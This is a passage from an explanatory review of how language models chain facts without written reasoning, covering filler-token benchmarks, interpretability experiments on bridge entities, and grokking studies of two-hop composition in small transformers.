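The numbers from 1 to 300 are filler tokens, text that adds no information but gives the network more positions to process before it answers. Adding them nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score and Opus 4's two-hop score. Repeating the question several times helped about as much, and the Claude models' accuracy rose smoothly with more filler or more repetitions.

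This is a little surprising, because filler gives a transformer no extra depth. If a fact is stored only below the layer that identifies the bridge, the model can't use it no matter how many numbers follow the question. Filler does give the network more places to attempt a lookup and hold the result. The large gains therefore suggest that some two-hop failures come from weak or crowded recall, not only from facts being stored too low in the network.

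Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for the same effect in models with public weights so that they could also examine hidden states. Their two-hop task asks for the last letter of the name of a state's capital. Rows of dots raised accuracy from 61 to 70 per cent in DeepSeek V3 and from 69 to 75 per cent in Kimi K2. A single letter is easier to guess than Greenblatt's answers, so the gains are more informative than the absolute scores. Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar scale, gained only four points on this task and nothing on addition. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model cannot attend to the question from those earlier positions.

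Most of their analysis of the networks' internals used addition questions, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens showed the first number at the early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers still appeared but the total did not. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, which is the failure the compositionality gap is meant to isolate.

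To test whether the model uses what it stores at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that add the same given number to different facts, and copied the attention data for those positions from one run into the other. The answer to the question the data came from rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and became the output in 13 per cent of cases. The effect is partial, and these questions need only one stored fact, but the result shows that filler positions hold intermediate results that influence the answer.

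Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 complete tables of facts in the prompt, such as every year with its physics laureate, so that the model could follow a chain by matching text instead of recalling facts. When the material was repeated, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 per cent of four-hop questions. It can therefore follow a chain within a single answer, though it does badly on the same hops from memory, so the difficulty lies largely in retrieving stored facts one after another.

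### Sums are easier than chains

Greenblatt also tested sums whose lookups don't depend on each other, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Models were better at adding the answers to N questions than at following N hops, although he had expected a larger difference. Gemini 3 Pro was often close even when it missed the exact total. With six numbers to add, it came within 10 of the right total three quarters of the time, when the typical total was 288.

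The contrast is sharper when the model must take another step that depends on the sum. When Greenblatt repeated the question five times, Opus 4.5 added two facts correctly 85.7 per cent of the time. When he asked instead for the element with that total as its atomic number, the model's score fell to 7.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, fell from 89.0 to 36.0 per cent. Naming an element from its atomic number is easy on its own, but it is hard here because the network does not have the number until it has finished the sum.

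Results on these questions settle most of a prediction that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made in January 2023. He proposed that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and turned the idea into questions on the prediction market Manifold. The easier one was whether a model could, by 2026, give the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in 128 out of 128 attempts. The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80 per cent of the time with filler and 20 per cent without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never succeeded.

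Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong about both questions. This is clear for the easier one. The evidence on the harder question, the only one with a step that depends on an earlier result, came from one model that was given a lot of help. Gao's terms also required the model to always pick its most likely next token. In that setting Gemini still reasoned before answering, which made the attempt invalid. With slightly more randomness, and retries until it answered without reasoning, it was right eight times out of eight.

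### Models later in 2026

By September, at least one model had become much better at the harder kind of question. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts. He instructed the models to answer with their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning on any of each model's 540 attempts. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

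One family of prompts shows how much harder each added hop makes the question. In the shortest version, the model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces one more name with a description: Belgrade becomes the capital farthest downstream on the Danube, the Danube becomes the longest river through Ulm, and Ulm becomes Einstein's birthplace.

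| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Adding the step from Ulm to the Danube barely lowers Astra's accuracy. With 50 attempts at each prompt, 62 and 70 per cent are not reliably different, and "the longest river through Ulm" may be almost a fixed name for the Danube. Starting from Einstein lowers accuracy far more. Subramani estimates that Astra manages roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

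Those estimates are less precise than Greenblatt's scores, and the two can't be read as a trend because the questions differ. Repeating a prompt 20 or 50 times measures how consistently a model answers that prompt, not how many different questions it can answer. Surnames mostly have between four and ten letters, so the element questions have only about seven likely answers, and Sol's 30 per cent on the Belgrade version could include a lot of guessing. There was also no systematic check of single hops. Still, guessing cannot explain the gap between 100 and 30 per cent, and Subramani made up many of the questions, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

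*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) provides less direct evidence for the same conclusion. On a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, GPT-5.5 was right 63 per cent of the time and Astra 100 per cent. This does not establish that Astra can chain ten facts from memory, because Opus 4.5 had also followed chains almost perfectly when the tables were in its prompt but did badly on stored facts. Filler still helps Astra where it has room to improve. Five hundred counting tokens raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points from a baseline of 77 per cent.

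Astra may differ from the earlier models in its design as well as its training. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, a network that passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. A second pass would let the network use a fact stored in its early layers after it has identified the bridge, and Subramani considers this a likely reason for the jump. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the gain to Astra's greater general intelligence, which doesn't explain what in the network makes the extra lookups possible.

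## How pretrained models reach a two-hop answer

A correct answer doesn't show how a model got from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. Researchers who examine the hidden states of pretrained models have proposed three accounts, which differ in the role they give to the bridge, John Lennon.

In the sequential account, the model does the two lookups in hop order, finding Lennon in its lower layers and his wife, Yoko Ono, in higher ones. Lennon should therefore become readable in the hidden states at an earlier layer than Ono. Replacing Lennon's representation with Bruce Springsteen's partway through the layers should change the answer to Patti Scialfa, and the model should tend to fail when it identifies Lennon in too late a layer.

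In the direct account, the network has learned something close to a single relation from songs to their performers' spouses. It doesn't need to represent Lennon, so he may never become readable from its hidden states, and altering any trace of him should not change the answer.

In the recall-and-extract account, the early layers recall many entities connected with the question at once, including Lennon and Ono, and later attention layers pick out the one that fits. Ono can therefore become readable before Lennon. Replacing Lennon should make Ono a less likely answer but not always rule her out, because some of the support for her doesn't depend on him.

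The accounts are not strict alternatives, since a model could use different routes for different questions, or several routes for one.

### Lookups in hop order

An early paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the sequential account on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. To test the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens at the end of a phrase such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and checked whether the original wording had given the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance. At the best layer, the original wording scored higher than the version with a different song in 71 per cent of cases in the 7B model and 78 per cent in the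 70B model. For the changed relation, the figures were 63 and 76 per cent.

For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state to raise Stevie Wonder's score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for the prompt that names him. This happened in 64 per cent of cases in the 7B model and 61 per cent in the 70B model, so the effect did not grow with model size. The researchers called the evidence substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second. They suggested that the flat second-hop result could explain why Press and colleagues had found that the compositionality gap did not narrow in larger models.

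Both tests succeeded together in roughly 40 per cent of cases, against a chance rate of 25 per cent, but this adds little evidence for the whole chain beyond the separate results. In the 7B model, the tests succeeded separately in 71 and 64 per cent of cases, so unrelated tests would succeed together in about 45 per cent, and the best joint rate was 46 per cent. The tests also count a tiny increase the same as a large one. In addition, the first-hop signal in the 7B model peaked in the last layer, with no later layer to use it.

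The results behind the averages vary widely by question type. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests in more than 64 per cent of cases. Questions asking for the national anthem of the country led by a named president exceeded that rate in every model.

Biran and colleagues traced the two hops through the layers of six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They started with 82,020 questions and dropped any that a model could answer from a shortened prompt such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge became readable at the end of the song title at layer 8 on average, and the answer became readable at the last position at layer 17. On average, the bridge became readable before the answer in all six models.

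They also checked that information travels between the two positions, in one test by blocking attention from the last position to the end of the title over seven consecutive layers and looking for a change in the answer. This test or one of two readouts detected a transfer in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. But Patchscopes found the bridge at the title in only 46 to 75 per cent of those questions. In the rest, either Patchscopes missed the bridge or the model answered without it.

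In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues collected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at layer 11.9 on average for these questions, compared with 8.9 for the questions it got right. Information from the song title reached the last position earlier on the failed questions, at layer 7.5 on average instead of 10.2. So on the failed questions, the model on average passed information on before it had identified the performer.

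This pattern is suggestive but inconsistent across models. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier on the failed questions. The two transfer figures also use different criteria. For failed questions, any change in the output counted as a sign of transfer, but for correct ones the answer had to become wrong. The looser criterion alone could make transfer seem to begin earlier for failed questions.

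### Moving a late state back

If a model identifies Lennon too late, running that representation through the earlier layers again should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They ran a prompt and saved a hidden state from a later layer, such as layer 20. Then they ran the same prompt again, inserted the saved state at the same token position in an earlier layer, such as layer 8, and let the rest of the pass continue as normal. The method adds no outside information, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the bridge entity.

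Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. The highest rate came from Pythia 6.9B, with the patch at the end of the title. A question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations. The figures are therefore upper limits on what the method could achieve if someone knew in advance which layers to choose, and Biran and colleagues do not present it as a practical technique. With hundreds of attempts per question, some repairs may also be luck, since disturbing a state can push a runner-up answer to the top without any new lookup. The 100 per cent success on questions the model already got right also means little, because one combination that left the answer unchanged was enough.

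In Llama 2 13B, the best patches at the last position copied a state from the upper layers into the lower ones. The sequential account predicts this if the network has identified the bridge but the remaining layers lack the second fact. In all four LLaMA models, patching the last position also repaired more questions than patching the title, though the difference in the 70B model was only half a percentage point. This suggests that the second hop fails more often than the first. Looped transformers build a second pass through the layers into the architecture, which is a more demanding test of the same idea.

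### Changing the bridge inside Claude

Biran and colleagues showed where the bridge becomes readable, but replacing it tests more directly whether a model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives Austin a probability of 98 per cent.

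Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the model's MLP blocks from 30 million features, components that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then drew an attribution graph, a map of which active features influence which others on one prompt. In this graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital city. Together these promote the answer Austin. The graph also has a direct link from the Dallas features to features that promote Austin, bypassing the Texas features. They concluded that the model uses a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

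The graph describes a stand-in model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. The researchers tested it by changing the real model's internal states. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model favoured other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found in a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento with 97 per cent probability. Switching on features for the Byzantine Empire instead led the model to answer Constantinople, although the researchers had to amplify them four times as much as the features for US states.

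The Dallas features stayed fully active during the California swap, so the shortcut to Austin was still available, but the swap overrode it. The two-step route can therefore control the answer. The experimenters set the strength of the replacement features themselves, so the test can't measure how much of the usual 98 per cent comes from each route. The example is also a selected success, since Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

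In July 2026, Anthropic researchers tested more questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in a hidden state alters the network's final states, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. They used this average to convert a hidden state into a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for changes in how information is encoded between layers.

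On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's top choice in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

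One objection is that the direction for "spider" may already contain some of the answer, so replacing it may simply replace 8 with 6. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The bridge swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network. If it had worked only by changing the answer contained in the direction, both swaps would have taken effect at the same depth.

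The researchers also tested whether the words the lens picks up help produce the answer or merely accompany the computation. For 90 prompts, they built a representation of the bridge without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over other prompts that imply the same entity. They split it into a part that a few lens words can express, which held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the small part redirected the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the small part at its original value, the rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect also depended on the lens words.

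Finally, they removed the ten strongest lens words at each position across a wide band of layers, except words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

This is the strongest evidence that recent models compute an answer from the bridge. Its main limitation is that the unmodified model answered almost all the questions correctly, so the study doesn't explain why models fail on harder ones. The swap also failed in 30 per cent of trials even in the larger models. In those trials the models may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have missed part of the bridge, since each lens direction corresponds to a single token and many names take several.

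### Answers with no visible bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick found no sign of a bridge for many of the two-hop questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly. They applied the logit lens to questions where the model got each hop and the combination right, and recorded how highly the lens ranked the input, the bridge and the answer in each layer. They excluded six of their 18 tasks because those six had fewer than ten such questions each.

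When the task was to translate an English word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym peaked clearly before the Spanish word appeared. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no director before it showed the year. The two tasks have the same formal structure, but the model seemed to process them differently. In 82 per cent of all the questions, the bridge either reached the top two places in the ranking at some layer or never rose above about tenth place.

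Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for an explanation in the geometry of the network's vectors. Every token has an input embedding, the vector the network starts with, and an output vector that the unembedding uses to score it. For each task, they fitted one shift that should take any input's embedding to its answer's output vector. They measured the fit by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in similar directions. The better a single shift fitted a task, the weaker the evidence of the bridge (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar correlations, from 0.61 to 0.75. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that pretraining can teach a network some two-step relations as single units, and that the network works through the steps only when it has no such unit.

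How often the bridge appeared was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so the model could get right answers whether or not the bridge appeared. Within individual tasks, the bridge often appeared in wrong answers too, so the fact that it looked clearer in correct answers overall was probably an effect of the mix of tasks.

The correlation rests on only 12 tasks, and it fell to 0.30 when a version of Patchscopes replaced the logit lens. The film result has a further problem because the lens follows only the first token of each entity. Llama 3 splits a four-digit year after its third digit, so the first token of 1942 is "194", and the analysis tracked the model's choice of decade, which the film alone might suggest. The model produces the last digit in another forward pass, where the director could matter. Years also have similar vectors, so a single shift could score well on cosine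 similarity without identifying the right year.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the model uses the bridges they could see by copying hidden states between tasks with the same first step, such as antonym-to-German and antonym-to-Spanish. When they inserted a state from a German question about one word into a Spanish question about another, the score for the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym rose. The state therefore carried the antonym itself, and the model used it. However, the new answer's score rose by only 0.20, while the old answer's fell by 0.95. They could not use this method to test whether a hidden director affects the year in the film task, because no other task had the same first step.

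### Answers that appear before the bridge

The recall-and-extract account comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions of up to four hops. Their main evidence is that the final answer sometimes becomes readable before the first bridge, a pattern they call layer-order inversion.

On average, Llama 3 8B shows inversion on four-hop but not two-hop questions, though many questions don't fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions, using only those where both the first bridge and the answer were readable at some layer.

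| Hops | Questions counted | Answer readable before first bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

More than a third of the two-hop questions therefore broke the expected order, even though the average followed it. Inversion became more common with each added hop. Liu and colleagues attribute this to what they call horizontal recall. By the last position, the network has processed the whole question, and the accumulated context can produce a likely answer without a lookup for every step. On this view, the ordered pattern that Biran and colleagues found is only the most likely path through a less strictly ordered process.

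The inversion depends partly on how Liu and colleagues measured it. They recorded the first layer at which Patchscopes named an entity, so a single chance match in a very early layer could set the result. They note that early-layer outputs can be noisy and may mention common countries or cities that happen to match an entity in the chain. When they discarded the 90 per cent of outputs that least resembled the question, the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 8B remained but shrank to about 0.2 layers (5.8 for the answer and 5.9 for the first bridge). GPT-J showed no such inversion on average, with its first bridge becoming readable at layer 5.4 and its answer at layer 9.5.

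The choice of questions may matter too. Liu and colleagues required the model to answer each hop correctly, but unlike Biran and colleagues, they did not remove questions that the model could answer from a stripped-down prompt. If the final relation is "official language", an early layer can produce "English" before the network has worked out which country the question is about. This guess would often be right and would look like early recall of the fourth hop.

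The steps of a longer chain can still occur in order. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The Jacobian lens showed 21 reaching the top of its list first, then 42 about 8 per cent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. Separate patching experiments found that the numbers affected the answer in the same order. The model has no stored facts to recall here and is unlikely to guess 49 from the context, so this example doesn't show that ordered steps are usual for chains of facts.

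### Readable but unused

An entity can be readable from a model's hidden states without contributing to its answer. On the questions that models got wrong in Biran and colleagues' study, the correct answer was still readable at the last position in 33 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For example, Patchscopes could produce "Yoko Ono" from a hidden state even though the model gave another answer.

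An intervention by Liu and colleagues raises the same doubt about early answers. They disturbed the song or other subject at the start of a chain, saved the resulting hidden states, inserted them one at a time into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early states at the last few positions mattered more than those at the subject, increasingly so on longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, states at the last positions mattered much less than those at the subject. Llama 3 8B is also the model in which the four-hop answer appeared before the first bridge, so its early answer was often readable but seems to have had little influence. Liu and colleagues compare the early answer to intuition, which biases the final choice without directing the reasoning, and they acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis.

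Whether a model uses a readable state can also depend on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never names its language, and "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens whatever they asked the model to do. When they replaced it with "French" and asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed the answers to questions about the language or facts connected with it, but it hardly ever changed the language in which the model continued the text.

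Failing to find a readable bridge is also weak evidence that the model took a direct route. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens mostly detect single tokens, and Patchscopes depends on the model being able to describe a state taken out of context. If the network represents a director in some other format, the director would not appear in Khandelwal and Pavlick's plots. A bridge swap avoids both problems only if the experimenter finds the right direction to swap, so a successful swap is better evidence than a failed one.

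### How far the accounts fit together

Liu and colleagues write the probability of an answer as a sum over routes. For two hops, leaving out minor routes, it is approximately

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(bridge | head, r₁) × P(answer | bridge, r₂) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct).

P(chain) and P(direct) are the network's weights on the two routes for a particular question. The sequential and direct accounts are then the two extremes, and the Dallas prompt lies between them because both routes were active. Under this formula, direct recall might matter more on long chains. If each hop succeeds nine times in ten, a four-hop chain succeeds only 66 per cent of the time, whereas a direct guess doesn't get worse in the same way with each added hop.

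This reconciliation is easy partly because the formula's weights can vary from question to question, which lets it fit almost any pattern of results. The formula is testable only if someone can estimate the weights in advance. Khandelwal and Pavlick's geometric measure comes closest so far, but it predicts when the bridge will be visible for a whole task, not how much an individual answer depends on it.

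Some of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. Biran and colleagues wrote out both relations, as in "the spouse of the performer of", which names the intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick used bare pairs to avoid pushing the model towards working in steps. The models also differ. Most of the evidence for direct routes and early answers comes from models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, while the clearest bridge swaps come from much more capable Claude models.

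The evidence fits a weaker form of the sequential account better than the strictest one. In the weaker form, the network often identifies the bridge first and the answer depends on it. The bridge swaps support this for familiar two-hop questions, and back-patching suggests that some failures happen because the second lookup comes too late. Liu and colleagues instead interpret back-patching as strengthening early recall of the answer, and the repair rates are consistent with both interpretations. The strictest form, in which every entity appears in hop order, doesn't fit the evidence. Even in Biran and colleagues' results, the answer became readable at the last position slightly before the bridge did in three of their six models, although the bridge had appeared earlier at the song title.

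The direct account has the least causal support, because most of the evidence for it is a failure to detect a bridge entity. It still explains a class of correct answers. By the criteria of the shortcut tests, a direct mapping is a shortcut, though it may work for a whole relation and not just one memorized pair. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect computing the bridge to generalize better to new combinations than a direct mapping, but they did not test this. Transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts allow a cleaner test than pretrained models do.

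## Transformers that learn composition by grokking

Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer from random weights. It first memorized its composed facts, then, after much more training on the same data, began to work them out through the bridge entity. The direct and sequential routes, which seem to coexist in pretrained models, appeared here one after the other. Because the researchers wrote every training example, they could also test which property of the data caused the change.

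### From memorizing to generalizing

The network uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 8 layers, 12 attention heads and hidden states of 768 numbers. The training data contains no sentences. Each entity and relation has its own token, and the network must predict the last token of a fact. If the artificial world contained the song example, one atomic fact would be the input "Imagine, performer" with the target "John Lennon", and the composed fact would be the input "Imagine, performer, spouse" with the target "Yoko Ono".

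Of the 40,000 atomic facts in the main experiment, 38,000 are ID. Each of these can serve as a first hop, and on average 19 ID facts can follow it, which gives about 722,000 possible ID chains. The training set includes 273,600 of them. Wang and colleagues describe this mix by the ratio

φ = (composed facts in the training set) / (ID atomic facts),

which here is 273,600 / 38,000 = 7.2.

After about 14,000 training steps, each on a batch of 512 examples, the network reproduced over 99 per cent of its training data. Its accuracy on held-out ID chains had not exceeded 9.2 per cent by then. That is far better than guessing among 2,000 entities, so the network had begun to generalize, but it appeared to have mostly memorized. With more training on the same examples, held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 700,000 steps, some 50 times as many. This late improvement is grokking,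 which Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported on small algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic.

Accuracy on OOD chains was still zero after 2 million steps, because the upper layers had stored only those facts that served as second hops in training. (The same kind of network did generalize to OOD facts when the task was to compare an attribute of two entities.)

This pattern held under several changes to the set-up. Larger networks needed fewer training steps but behaved the same way. Wang and colleagues also tried giving each entity two tokens, like a first name and a surname, so that many entities shared a name. ID generalization came later when more entities shared each name, but it always came, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained a standard 8-layer transformer on a graph of the same size. It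 also memorized first and then generalized ID, but it never generalized OOD, however long they trained it. Venuto and Venuto also found OOD accuracy near zero when they used the original mix of training data.

### Two lookups, with layer 5 in between

Wang and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind the ID answers in a network trained at a ratio of 9.0, using 300 of its training examples. They read hidden states with the logit lens and tested them with activation patching, replacing the state at each position and layer with the state from a run in which one input token was different.

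The circuit that remained after they discarded the weak connections works as follows:

1. At the position of the first relation ("performer"), the lower layers look up the first hop. After layer 5, the state there holds John Lennon.
2. At the position of the second relation ("spouse"), the lower layers mostly carry the relation forward unused. Changing the song or the first relation doesn't affect the state at this position after layer 5.
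3. The upper layers combine the two states, retrieve Lennon's spouse from a second store of facts, and leave Yoko Ono in the last state, which determines the output.

This is the sequential account of two-hop reasoning.

The researchers repeated the tests on copies of the network saved during training to see how the circuit formed. When the network had just fitted its data, the bridge was already easy to read after layer 5, but changing that state had very little effect on the answer. This effect grew greatly during grokking. Over the same period, the second relation became easier to read after layer 5 at its own position, which suggests that the network had stopped using it in the lower layers and instead carried it to the upper layers. The network therefore mostly built the second lookup during grokking. Wang and colleagues infer that before grokking, it mostly linked the three input tokens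 directly to a memorized answer.

The input format probably explains why the bridge appeared so early. At "performer", the network has processed only "Imagine" and "performer", so its state there is the same whether or not a second relation follows. For the atomic fact, the correct output at that position is John Lennon. Training on atomic facts therefore pushes the state towards Lennon in composed questions too, and the network learns their first hop with almost no extra training. A readable but unused bridge also appears in pretrained models, where it is hard to interpret. In this network, it marks a stage of training when the first lookup exists but nothing yet depends on it.

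### Counting what each circuit must store

Wang and colleagues adopt an explanation from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) for why a network that already answers nearly all its training questions correctly would change how it does so. Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed that two kinds of circuit compete inside a network that groks. A memorizing circuit stores each training example separately. A general circuit applies a rule, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, takes longer to find it. Both fit the training data, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights.

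The difference matters because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Once both circuits exist, the network can lower its total penalty by strengthening the efficient one and letting the other shrink, and test accuracy rises as this happens. Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict new behaviour. If a grokked network is trained further on too small a data set, memorizing becomes more efficient than generalizing, and the network should lose its ability to generalize. They observed this and called it ungrokking. They also predicted and found partial generalization when the data set was near the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, with 83 per cent test accuracy in one run.

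Wang and colleagues apply the idea to composition by counting facts. A network that memorizes must store all 40,000 atomic facts and all 273,600 composed ones, 313,600 in all. The general circuit stores the 40,000 atomic facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of every fact that occurs as a second hop in training. The second copy holds at most 38,000 facts, because the 2,000 OOD facts never occur in a training chain. The general circuit therefore stores at most 78,000 facts, about a quarter as many.

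The same arithmetic gives the comparison at the other ratios that the researchers used in their experiments on composition.

| Ratio φ | Items the memorizing circuit stores | Items the general circuit stores, at most | How many times more for memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 245,200 | 78,000 | 3.1 |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | 78,000 | 4.0 |
| 9.0 | 382,000 | 78,000 | 4.9 |
| 12.6 | 518,800 | 78,000 | 6.7 |
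| 18.0 | 724,000 | 78,000 | 9.3 |

Adding composed facts increases how much a memorizing circuit must store, but it doesn't raise the upper limit on what the general circuit must store. If grokking happens because the general circuit stores facts more efficiently, it should happen sooner with a higher ratio of composed to atomic facts or with stronger weight decay. Wang and colleagues confirmed both predictions.

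The count only approximates efficiency. It leaves out the circuitry that moves the bridge from one position to another, which the researchers expect to be small compared with tens of thousands of stored facts. Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of both circuits in their own tasks, but the composition study did not measure how much weight each circuit uses. The count also indicates only which solution is more efficient in the end, not how many training steps the network needs to find it.

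### The ratio and the amount of data

Raising the ratio with a fixed number of entities also enlarges the training set, so more data could explain the faster grokking. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues held the ratio at 9.0 and varied the number of entities. The delay between fitting the training set and generalizing, measured in passes through the training data, hardly changed, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero for every size.

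The fact count predicts this. With n entities, 20 facts each and 95 per cent of the facts ID, the memorizing circuit stores n × (20 + 19φ) items and the general circuit at most n × 39. Dividing one by the other gives

(20 + 19φ) / 39,

and n has dropped out. Doubling the number of entities doubles the cost of both circuits, and only φ changes their relative cost.

Earlier explanations of grokking, including that of Varma and colleagues, emphasized a critical data set size above which a network generalizes. Wang and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data matters instead, but the two positions are closer than they sound. In a task such as modular addition, the rule takes the same capacity to store however many sums the network trains on, so every extra example favours the general circuit. In the graph of facts, each new entity brings 20 atomic facts that no rule can predict, and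 both the general and the memorizing circuit have to store them. In both settings, extra examples favour generalization when the rule already covers them.

At the highest ratio, 18.0, the delay disappears. The network answered 96.7 per cent of ID test questions correctly before its training accuracy had levelled off, so it can learn the rule without long training past the point of memorization. But at this ratio the training set contains about 684,000 of the 722,000 possible ID chains, or roughly 95 per cent.

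A larger data set still takes more steps per pass, which affects how to read a result from Venuto and Venuto. Using a training set modified to bring about OOD generalization, they compared the full graph with a smaller one of 200 entities and 20 relations. The network generalized much sooner on the smaller graph. They attributed this to density, since each entity there has all 20 relations, whereas each entity in the full graph has 20 out of 200. But both runs had the same number of steps, and the smaller graph has a tenth as many atomic facts. If the ratios were similar, the network went through the smaller training set about ten times as often, which could explain much of the difference even if density had no effect.

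### Higher ratios with real questions and sentences

Real data sets fall well short of these ratios. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) found that 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions built from Wikipedia, has about one composed fact for every two atomic ones, a ratio of 0.5. At that ratio, the general circuit has little or no advantage in the number of facts it must store, because almost every composed example may need its own second-hop fact in the upper layers. Abramov and colleagues put the practical threshold for slow grokking at a ratio of around 3.6.

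They also derive a limit on the ratio. A first-hop fact can start only as many two-hop chains as its bridge entity has facts. In a large random graph, the average ratio for two-hop chains therefore cannot exceed the average number of facts per entity, and for chains of n hops the limit is that number to the power n − 1. The two-hop limit is 20 in Wang and colleagues' graph, but only 2 or 3 in a knowledge base where most entities have two or three facts, whatever the choice of training questions. If pretraining works similarly, models should be better at chaining facts through bridges that have many facts. GPT-4o's much higher scores on country questions than on year questions fit that expectation, though other explanations also fit these scores.

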